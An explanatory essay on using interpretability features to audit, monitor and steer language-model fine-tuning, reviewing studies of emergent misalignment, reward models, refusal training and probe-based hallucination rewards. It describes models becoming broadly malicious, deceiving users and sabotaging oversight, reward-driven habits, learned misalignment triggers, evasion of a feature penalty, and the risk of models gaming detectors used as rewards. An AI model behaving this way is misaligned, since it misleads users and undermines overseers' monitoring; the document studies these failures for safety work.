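The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but would have led a developer to expect a mild bias, when the model named Reagan almost every time. The fourth has the wrong direction. Training on a control dataset also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so the cause was probably something about fine-tuning in general, which an average of the data can't capture.

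The safety predictions would have misled a developer choosing between datasets. The method correctly predicted that all four datasets tested would make the model more willing to comply with attacks. But it ranked two sets of ordinary instructions as the most harmful, at 47% and 52%, and after training these were the least harmful, at 42% and 45%.

Predicting the panda result with this method took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for training the model. However, the researchers tried a range of steering strengths and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome would have to choose the strength some other way.

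### A warning sign during fine-tuning

If prediction before training is unreliable, a developer can monitor the features during training. The best-known evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

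In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. To look for the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million components. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most. They then steered with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

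The strongest of the ten features fires on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

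The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. The researchers had used some of the same models to find the feature, which makes this result less impressive.

A more useful experiment varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in the test scores once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

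A rise at 5% could be a false alarm, since the model might really have been harmless at that point. However, one result suggests that the feature can detect problems the main test misses. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. Before relying on the feature as an alarm, a developer would also need to know how often it rises after harmless fine-tuning.

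The researchers knew what they were looking for, which made the search much easier. They also ranked components by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. But the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so these changes stood out. A full post-training run alters far more of the model, and the SAE may no longer fit it well by the end.

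A warning also doesn't identify the examples responsible. Goodfire tried to find the examples behind a harmful behaviour that arose naturally during OLMo 2's DPO training. The researchers tested whether a ranking of the training data had found the cause by retraining the model with the top 30,000 examples removed, or with the preferred and rejected labels swapped on those examples.

### Reading the reward

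In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training responses, so there is no fixed set of responses to audit before training, though a developer can still examine the reward.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

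The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and some of the model's goblin-filled answers ended up in later fine-tuning data. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Comparing the rewards was simple, but somebody had to notice the word first.

An SAE could, in principle, list what a reward model favours without anyone suggesting a word first. Many reward models compute their score as $r = w_r \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the final activation. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying such models, replaces $h$ with its SAE components:

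$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

The number $w_r \cdot d_i$ is how much each unit of component $i$ adds to the reward. If $w_r$ is (2, −1) and a component's direction is (0.6, 0.8), each unit of it adds 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A developer could sort all the components by this number and look for any that shouldn't affect the reward.

Other researchers build the reward model directly from SAE components. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found that components for ethical considerations and for structured, analytical content were associated with responses that people prefer. *SparseRM* (2025) examined the ten most prominent components in a model that judges whether answers are truthful. Four had labels clearly related to correctness, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks", but the role of the other six is less obvious.

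Nadaf's own results are a reason for caution about such lists. In two open reward models, Nadaf measured how much each attention part and MLP contributed to the score, then swapped its output between a preferred and a rejected response to see how much the score changed. In these tests, a part's contribution was a poor guide to the effect of swapping it. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. In one case, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping the first MLP had the largest effect, 30.3 points. The test covered only three response pairs per model, and Nadaf has not yet run the SAE version. A developer who finds a suspicious feature this way should still change it and check whether the reward changes.

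## How can features change what a model learns?

A developer who finds an unwanted lesson in the training data can delete the examples that teach it, but those examples may also teach something useful, and the lesson may be spread thinly over thousands of them. After auditing the preference dataset Dolci, Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways of removing one concept from what a model learns while keeping the rest. They treat all four as changes to one formula that connects the reward to the trained model's probabilities.

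### From reward to probability

The audit relied on a formula for the best possible trained model. To derive it, write out the KL-penalised objective for a single prompt:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where the sums run over all possible responses $y$. The formula multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

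$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

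Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely before training, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After training, the first response has a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 73%. Now suppose that 0.8 of its reward came from flattery, which the graders liked but the developer doesn't want. Reward shaping subtracts that share by replacing $r$ with $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ is the flattery feature's score. If $\lambda s$ is 0.8, the first response's reward falls to 0.2, and its probability becomes $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4} + e^1)$, or 35%. Training now favours the second response, which was better apart from the flattery.

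The subtraction assumes the reward is a sum of separate contributions, one for each concept. If flattering answers also tend to be patient and friendly, a flattery score may partly measure friendliness, and subtracting it will also remove some of the reward for friendliness. Most of the failures Bhalla and colleagues report are of this kind.

### Four places to intervene

In data filtering, a classifier scores the training data for an unwanted concept, and the developer removes the whole examples or single tokens with the highest scores. To stop a model from learning to overuse bold text, the developer could use token filtering to remove the bold passages but keep the rest of each answer.

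In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, such as an instruction to use bold formatting heavily, and removes it after training. Because the request already makes bold text likely, the model can fit training answers that use bold without becoming more inclined to use it in general.

Activation steering serves the same purpose but uses a vector. The developer adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during training and stops adding it afterwards.

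Reward shaping changes the score. DPO has no explicit reward, so Bhalla and colleagues put the correction inside its loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)} + \lambda\,(s_c - s_r)\right)$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the feature's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. A pair's push on the model is proportional to 1 minus the sigmoid. When training begins, the first two terms are 0, so this factor is 0.5 without the correction. If the preferred response scores 3 for bold text, the rejected one scores 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the correction is 2 and the factor falls to 0.12. If the scores are swapped, it rises to 0.88. So the model learns less from pairs in which the preferred response scores higher for bold text, and more from pairs in which the rejected response does.

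The smaller push can also have side effects. It applies to everything in the pair, so if the bold answer was also the more accurate one, the model at first learns less about accuracy from that pair.

In the refusal experiments described below, the researchers computed all the scores once, using a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The responses were fixed too, so the model being trained could not change its scores by changing its activations.

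### Why steering towards a trait can stop the model learning it

Pushing a model towards flattery during training can make it flatter less afterwards, because the vector does part of the fitting that the weights would otherwise have to do.

Suppose the log-odds of a flattering answer are $a + m$, where $a$ comes from the model's weights and $m$ from steering. The model starts with $a = 0$, so it flatters half the time. In the training data, 80% of the answers flatter, a log-odds of about 1.4. Ordinary training raises $a$ to about 1.4, so the model flatters 80% of the time.

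If the developer steers with $m = 1.4$, the steered model fits the data from the start, so training leaves $a$ unchanged. Without the vector, the finished model flatters 50% of the time, as it did before training. With $m = 2.5$, the steered model flatters too much, so training lowers $a$ to −1.1 and the finished model flatters only 25% of the time. Steering can also strengthen a trait the developer wants. With $m = -1$, training raises $a$ to 2.4 to fit the same data, and the finished model shows the trait 92% of the time.

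Bhalla and colleagues draw on earlier evidence that prompts and steering each add to a model's log-odds for a concept in roughly this way. The same arithmetic therefore applies to inoculation prompting. If a prompt doesn't make the model show the trait, $m$ is 0 and the prompt changes nothing.

Bhalla and colleagues' method resembles two earlier ones. Like preventative steering, it adds a direction during training, but they test steering both towards and away from a trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept's representation during training, whereas their method aims to change how much the concept contributes to the reward.

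### Traits that the researchers planted

In the first experiments, the researchers added traits to the data themselves, so they knew how the model should behave without those traits. They chose cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, a refusal to take sides, and a habit of working the word "goblin" into everything. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the example answers in Dolci and replaced about 5% of its preference pairs. In the new pairs, the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one answered the same prompt neutrally.

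The researchers also had to alter the example answers because DPO does not easily teach a model to do something it almost never does. After the full training procedure, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions.

All four methods could substantially reduce the planted traits, although the size of the reduction depended on the trait and the method. Token filtering was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer, such as formality. The goblin habit was an exception because it depends on particular words.

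The planted traits are an easy test because the two responses in each new pair differed mainly in the trait, and the researchers could generate as many clean examples of it as they needed. The directions for these traits ranked responses that showed the trait above neutral ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

Some of those directions were still poor steering vectors. The one for avoiding conflict had an AUROC of 0.99, but its best steering score was only 0.20 out of 2, compared with 1.58 for overconfidence. Reward shaping needs only a reliable score, so it can use a direction that detects a trait well even if adding the direction to activations has little effect.

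### Removing one habit changes its neighbours

In the next test, the researchers used Dolci unmodified. Ordinary DPO makes Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, emoji, tables, em dashes and horizontal rules. The researchers targeted one of these at a time and used a text search to count all five in the answers, which is more objective than asking another model to judge style.

They measured each method's recovery, which is how far it moved the model back towards its behavior before DPO. If a model used bold text in 20% of answers before DPO and 60% afterwards, an intervention that reduced the figure to 30% would have a recovery of 75%. A recovery above 100% would mean the model used bold text in fewer answers than before DPO.

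Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, generally with little loss of accuracy on 17 reasoning tests. But results varied a lot with the tool that supplied the score. The tools included differences in averages, linear probes, attention probes and SAE components.

Every method also strongly affected styles it wasn't meant to change. Removing bold text might also remove tables and emoji, which would suit someone who wants plain prose but not someone who only dislikes emoji. The linear probes seemed to detect decorated text in general, even though the researchers had included examples of one other style among each probe's negative training examples to try to make it specific.

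SAE components caused fewer side effects but also removed less of the target style. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to SAEs splitting a concept across several components, which they also had to allow for in the audit. One component may respond to bold text in Markdown and another to bold text in LaTeX, so a developer who uses only the first will miss the second. Combining all the relevant components might help, but they left methods that account for the relationships between styles to future work.

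### Refusals on four models

The researchers next tried to prevent the loss of refusals that they had predicted from the audit. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, training the three smaller ones on Dolci and the largest on Tülu 3's preference data.

For each model, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and used that direction to score every response for refusal. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. Reward shaping used a negative $\lambda$, which raises the reward for refusing instead of lowering it. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so they dropped it.

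The first figure in each table cell is the average share of harmful responses across several safety tests, so lower is better. The second is the share of harmless requests that the model answered in a separate test, so higher is better.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 5.9% / 82.0% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
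| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 9.4% / 91.6% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 11.6% / 99.6% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 17.9% / 98.4% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in every model. It also kept DPO's gains in reasoning, with accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. Filtering can only keep the model from learning something in the data, but giving the shaping term more weight can teach the model to refuse more than the data alone would. That is how the 70B model's rate of harmful responses fell to 0.3%, from 7.4% before DPO.

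Bhalla and colleagues conclude that reward shaping is the only method that fairly consistently improves refusals of harmful requests without adding needless ones. Their figures for harmless requests don't fit this conclusion well. With reward shaping, all four models answered a smaller share of harmless requests than with ordinary DPO, by 3.6 to 17.6 percentage points, and three answered a smaller share than before DPO. With filtering, all four models gave fewer harmful responses and answered more harmless requests than before DPO, although the fall in harmful responses was tiny for Llama 8B.

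On the 70B model, filtering leaves 50 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and 60 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones, compared with 3 and 144 for the method that uses $\lambda$. Since harmless requests are far more common in real use, many developers would prefer filtering or a smaller $\lambda$. The researchers found that changing $\lambda$ moves a model smoothly between safety and usefulness, so the extra refusals are partly due to the value chosen. The direction may also contribute to them, because it came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones and may respond to dangerous subject matter as well as to refusing.

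For the two smaller models, the table shows the best result from several settings, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results. The filtering and reward-shaping results on the two larger models are more convincing because the researchers tried only one setting of each method.

### How training weakened the steering vector

Steering did much worse than reward shaping on the two larger models, and it also had an unexpected effect on the vector. For steering, the researchers selected pairs whose preferred response was a refusal and pushed the model away from refusing while it trained on them. As in the earlier example with $m = -1$, the idea was that to overcome the push, the weights would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse.

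But a model can also fit the data by becoming less sensitive to the push. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are $a + km$, where $m = -2$ is the push and $k$ is the model's sensitivity to the vector, which starts at 1. Fitting the data requires log-odds of 2. Training could raise $a$ to 4, and without the push, the finished model would refuse 98% of the time. Training could also reduce $k$ to 0 and raise $a$ only to 2, and the finished model would refuse 88% of the time. The second model fits the training data equally well, but it has learned less about refusing and no longer responds to the vector.

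To see whether this had happened, the researchers steered the trained models at a range of strengths on 200 held-out prompts and measured how often they refused. The original vector had less effect on the models trained with steering, mainly when it pushed them towards complying. Training might only have rotated the refusal direction, so the researchers computed a new vector from each trained model. The new vectors also had less effect than normal, but the reduction was smaller, so rotation seems to explain only part of the change.

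The other training methods mostly left the vector working as before, and so did a different way of steering, in which the researchers changed the activations for rejected refusals instead of preferred ones. Pairs with a rejected refusal teach a model to comply. Steering the model away from refusal on these pairs makes the rejected refusal unlikely from the start, so training needs to change the weights less. On the 70B model, this version cut harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the first version, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests.

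Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering forces the change through one layer, which creates pressure during training to work around it, while reward shaping leaves open how training satisfies the loss. A developer who also wants to steer the finished model therefore has good reason to test the steering vector again after training.

### Narrow behaviours were harder to remove

The audit had also found four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each and tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning the behaviours. Lower figures are better throughout the table.

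| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) | 12% |
| Questionable fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keyword filter) | 7% |
| Invented links on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 (link filter) | 15% |
| Praise for speculative physics (average score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) | 44% |

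Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented more than nine times as many links as before DPO. Physics flattery fell by a larger proportion, but with 100 prompts the drop could be due to chance. The table shows only the best method tried for each behaviour. Removing the whole cluster of prompts about benchmarks, for example, left the model slightly better at naming benchmarks (28%).

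The link filter removed 9,732 pairs (3.75% of the dataset) whose preferred response contained a web address. Since most of the increase remained, much of it must come from other pairs, perhaps those favouring detailed answers full of references. Bhalla and colleagues explain the fan fiction in a similar way. Any preference pair that encourages fan fiction in general may also strengthen the questionable kind, which the model had already learned from its example answers.

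General sycophancy was also hard to change, because the preference data contained few clear examples beyond the physics questions. Raising $\lambda$ only brought sycophancy back to roughly its earlier level, and very large values reduced accuracy.

Strengthening a common trait was much easier. The researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, repeatedly doubling the weight from 1 to 32. The model became more playful each time, but its average accuracy on the reasoning tests fell by 0.3 percentage points at the lowest weight and by 10.7 at the highest. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 25.5% to 0.3% at the highest weight.

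Applying the reward to fewer examples avoided most of this damage. To make a model's creative writing more poetic, the researchers shaped the reward only on about 6,400 pairs of stories, poems, lyrics and scripts, or 2.4% of the data. Accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary DPO's at every weight up to 64. One of these models gained 40 Elo points on a creative writing test, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons with the unshaped model. Its answers to other prompts were almost unchanged.

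### New kinds of prompt and emergent misalignment

Most of these measurements used prompts from outside Dolci. The planted traits and formatting habits appeared in answers to separate benchmark questions, and the safety tests included jailbreaks. The interventions therefore affected answers to new prompts, at least for broad habits. The tests of playful and poetic writing covered only single exchanges, so they don't show whether the change would last through a long conversation.

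Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the unwanted behaviour appears on subjects far from that of the training data. Bhalla and colleagues did not test their methods against it, but several other groups have studied related methods. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the prompt.

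The broadest comparison is in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Riché, Tan and colleagues trained models on data with one wanted and one unwanted trait, in nine combinations across five model families. For one combination, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned in general. A method that prevents all learning would fail this test, because the model wouldn't learn to answer in French.

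Inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best balance among the existing methods. Concept ablation did worse on average, and a KL penalty on unrelated text did worst. The rankings varied a lot between combinations, and the averages have wide confidence intervals.

Riché and colleagues also proposed a method that starts by training a small LoRA correction on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They attach it with its weights frozen while a second LoRA learns from the mixed data, then keep only the second. This is similar to steering towards the trait, but with trained weights in place of the vector. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but also lost more of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants that learn how strongly to apply the first LoRA kept more of the wanted traits.

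Their results support the earlier prediction about prompts that don't produce the trait. In three of the nine combinations, the model couldn't or wouldn't show the unwanted trait on request, and inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. In one of the three, a safety-trained model refused to write hate speech, and in another, the trait was using a cipher the model had never learned. Preventative steering worked in two of the three, and the new LoRA method in all three.

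Another weakness of inoculation prompting is that a model trained under a request for bad behaviour may learn to behave badly whenever it sees a similar prompt. Riché and colleagues could bring the unwanted trait back with prompts that shared keywords with the training prompt, copied its structure, or even told the model not to do what the training prompt had requested. Their basic LoRA method left fewer and weaker such triggers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the same problem and cites a small experiment in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment also became the strongest triggers. A developer who tests the model only on ordinary prompts would miss these triggers.

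Mixing other data into the training set may be as effective as changing the model's internals. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and got the best overall results by adding safety examples. It chose examples where an aligned model and a misaligned one differed most in how well they predicted the text.

The closest independent test of a penalty on features comes from two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice about one subject at a time. They first looked for SAE components that cause misalignment, using an SAE released by Goodfire. To qualify, a component had to make the original model misaligned when they strengthened it and make a misaligned model behave better when they reversed it. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

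$$\lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; f_k - f_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the strength of component $k$ in the model being trained, and $f_k^{\text{base}}$ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. If the original strength is 2, a rise to 5 incurs a penalty of 9 and a fall to 1 incurs none. For components that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to falls instead.

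Components found using bad financial advice also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on prompts not used to choose the components. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at the narrow task fell by about 4%.

The model still learned the narrow task, which was to give bad advice, but the penalty prevented bad behaviour from spreading beyond it. Riché and colleagues object to tests of this kind because a method that stops any behaviour from spreading beyond the training subject would also do well. This penalty is less likely to block all spreading because it targets only a few components, but the test doesn't show whether a good habit would still spread normally.

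With much longer training, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other components or layers for the same purpose, and changes to the method only partly restored its effect. Their penalty depends on the trained model's own activations, so the model can lower it by representing the behaviour in another way. The model can't do this with the fixed scores in Bhalla and colleagues' refusal experiments, but neither Riché and colleagues nor Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested that form of reward shaping against emergent misalignment.

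## Can a feature serve as the reward, and still work as a monitor afterwards?

In the refusal experiments, the responses and their scores were fixed before training began. Reinforcement learning gives a model more freedom, because it writes new responses throughout training. If a detector supplies the score, the model may learn to score well without changing its behaviour. The bad behaviour would then continue, and the developer would have lost the means of noticing it. Researchers have observed this in experiments, as Goodfire's Dan Balsam acknowledges in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

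*Features as Rewards*, from February 2026, is the most complete attempt to use features as a reward without this happening. Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less, which here means making fewer factual claims that a web search doesn't support.

### Four probes in place of a fact-checker

Checking a paragraph of biography takes a person or a language model with web search. Reinforcement learning would have needed almost 12 million such checks. Prasad and colleagues instead collected a smaller number of verdicts in advance and trained probes to predict them.

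Gemma first answered about 21,000 questions that call for detailed facts about subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% of them and no support for 23%. The rest had too little evidence or got conflicting verdicts.

The researchers then showed Gemma each unsupported claim, told it that a grader had flagged the claim, and asked it to keep, retract or correct it. Gemma did this badly. It kept 39% of the claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the mistake without adding a new one. Its retractions were better, and 69% of them withdrew the right thing, but it retracted only 13% of the time.

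This data trained four probes, all on the original Gemma's activations:

- The localisation probe reads an answer token by token and marks where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the chance that a claim is a hallucination. Its AUROC was 0.94 on held-out data.
- The correction probe estimates the chance that a correction fixes the mistake.
- The retraction probe estimates the chance that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

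Prasad and colleagues offer possible reasons why a model might state a claim as fact while its activations mark the claim as doubtful. A model has to be able to invent things, for example when it writes fiction, and it may be uncertain whether the user wants facts. Ordinary post-training may reward confident answers, because few graders check them. The part of the model that checks a fact may also be poorly connected to the part that writes the answer.

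### From a probe's score to a reward

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model in training, called the student, answers a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers. The localisation and classification probes use its activations to flag claims with at least a 70% estimated chance of being false.
3. The student writes 32 replies to each flagged claim, and each reply keeps, retracts or corrects it.
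4. The frozen copy reads the replies, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.
5. Training makes a reply more likely if it scored above the average of its group of 32, and less likely if it scored below.

Leaving out some refinements, the update to the student follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where $y$ is a reply, $r(y)$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the student writes $y$. Because the probes read the frozen copy, the student can raise its reward only by writing different text. A developer could also run the probe on the student itself and train directly through it, which Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls an "extremely bad idea" in the interview.

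The probe's score is only part of the reward. The frozen Gemma also checks whether a reply is readable, whether it is specific, and whether it really is a correction or a retraction. Unreadable or overlong replies receive −0.2, and vague ones receive 0. A correction that passes these checks gets the correction probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, with the maximum reduced to 0.65 if the correction is not specific enough.

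Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so retractions earn less:

$$r = 0.65 \times \text{clip}(p - \lambda,\; 0.1,\; 0.95)$$

Here $p$ is the retraction probe's score, and "clip" keeps the value within the two limits. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the replies and falls when they make up less. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and each probe's score is 0.8, a good correction gets a reward of 0.8 and a good retraction gets 0.46.

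This penalty probably made a big difference. After 60 training steps, the student properly retracted about half of the hallucinations that the monitor had caught, but it fixed under 3% of them, less than before training. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new questions and reported 58% fewer hallucinations. That reduction is the combined effect of the student, the monitor and the software that inserts the student's replies into its answers. The table shows how the average number of hallucinations per answer fell, with the student choosing the best of 32 replies to each flagged claim.

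| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Student, with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Student, with its replies inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that the replies fixed or retracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points come from the student itself. Training rewarded only its replies to flagged claims, so this improvement spread to its ordinary writing. The student still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not improve by making fewer claims.

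The next 35 points come from changing the text while the student is still writing. When the monitor flags a claim, the software inserts the student's retraction or correction right after it, and the student continues from there instead of building on the mistake. Seeing itself correct errors also seems to make the student more careful. It made slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer, but the share that were hallucinations fell from 25% to 16%, so reluctance to make claims explains little of the fall.

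The last 13 points come from direct repairs. The monitor caught 5.4 of the remaining 9.6 hallucinations, and the student fixed or retracted 3.1 of those. The student also retracted or "corrected" 0.9 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake, which leaves a net gain of 2.2. Corrections appear after the original claims, so a reader still sees the mistakes.

A developer who released only the student's weights would get the 10-point improvement. A developer could also use the monitor and the inserted replies without reinforcement learning. The next table applies the paper's formula to several versions of the system. For the last column, the software records the student's replies separately and counts the hallucinations they resolve.

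| Model | Reduction, replies inserted | Reduction, replies kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 31% | 6% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the reward probes' training data (one run) | 39% | 10% |
| Gemma trained with feature rewards | 57% | 31% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 replies | 58% | 33% |

So more than half of the headline reduction does not require training on the feature reward. That training still raises the reduction from 31% to 57% with inserted replies, and it clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

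Choosing replies with the probes also worked better than choosing them by Gemma's own ratings. The original Gemma wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim. The replies the probes chose resolved 34% of the hallucinations the monitor had caught, compared with 22% for the replies Gemma rated highest on a scale of 1 to 10. Generating only one reply per claim resolved 17%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more.

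Training did little damage to the model's other abilities. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original model's, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

### What the reward costs

The researchers estimate that using Gemini to grade the first 300 steps would have cost at least $344,064, based on 32,768 replies per step and $35 per thousand web searches. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818, or about 1/90 as much, for 128 graphics processors running for 12.43 hours at $2.40 an hour each.

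This comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 replies. At one search fee per request, that comes to roughly $58,000. Including it brings the total to about $62,000, still less than a fifth of the cost of using Gemini throughout. The saving grows if the developer reuses the probes for several training runs.

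### Do the probes still work after training?

The localisation and classification probes act as the monitor, while the correction and retraction probes supply the reward. Training put direct pressure only on the reward probes, so evidence about one pair isn't conclusive for the other.

Prasad and colleagues measured the monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations it catches). They ran the monitor on the student's own activations, as a deployed system would. The "before" figures below come from the paper's counts for the original Gemma.

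| Setting | Precision, before → after training | Recall, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies kept separate | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| Replies inserted | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.56 |

On ordinary answers, the monitor worked about as well as before. Recall fell by 6 points when the software inserted replies, perhaps because the student had already stopped making the hallucinations that were easiest to catch. With a recall of 0.56, the monitor still missed 44% of the hallucinations.

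This is encouraging evidence that a monitor can keep working after a model update. It is much weaker evidence that a monitor would keep working if training rewarded the model for evading it, because the student got no reward for avoiding the two monitoring probes.

The reward probes did face that pressure, and the best sign that they remained reliable comes from a separate grader, Gemini. As training raised the probes' scores, the share of caught hallucinations that Gemini judged properly fixed or retracted rose from 17% to 52%. That share should not have risen this much if the student had only learned to get high scores from the probes.

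Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes work as well on the student's activations as on the frozen copy's. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 replies by the student. The chosen replies resolved 55.3% of caught hallucinations using the student's activations and 55.5% using the frozen copy's. The researchers conclude that the probes rank replies the same way with either set of activations, so a developer doesn't need to keep running the frozen copy after training.

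That test isn't very sensitive, though. A single reply from the student already resolved 52%, so choosing among 32 added only 3 points, compared with 14 before training. The student's replies may have become more alike, or the probes may have become worse at telling them apart. The software also chose between correcting and retracting by majority vote before it used the probe's score. Two sets of activations could easily give similar results when the choice matters so little.

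### What the student learned by mistake

As a side effect of the reward, Gemma went from keeping about 37% of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged to keeping almost none after training. A reply that kept a claim could never earn more than 0, even if the claim was true, so Gemma learned to always back down. A developer using this method would want to reward the model for defending true claims, and to check whether it also backs down when a user wrongly challenges it.

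One of the paper's randomly chosen examples shows a similar error. The student named two makers of surgical instruments, one real and one apparently invented, then corrected itself and wrote that neither had been a prominent manufacturer at the time.

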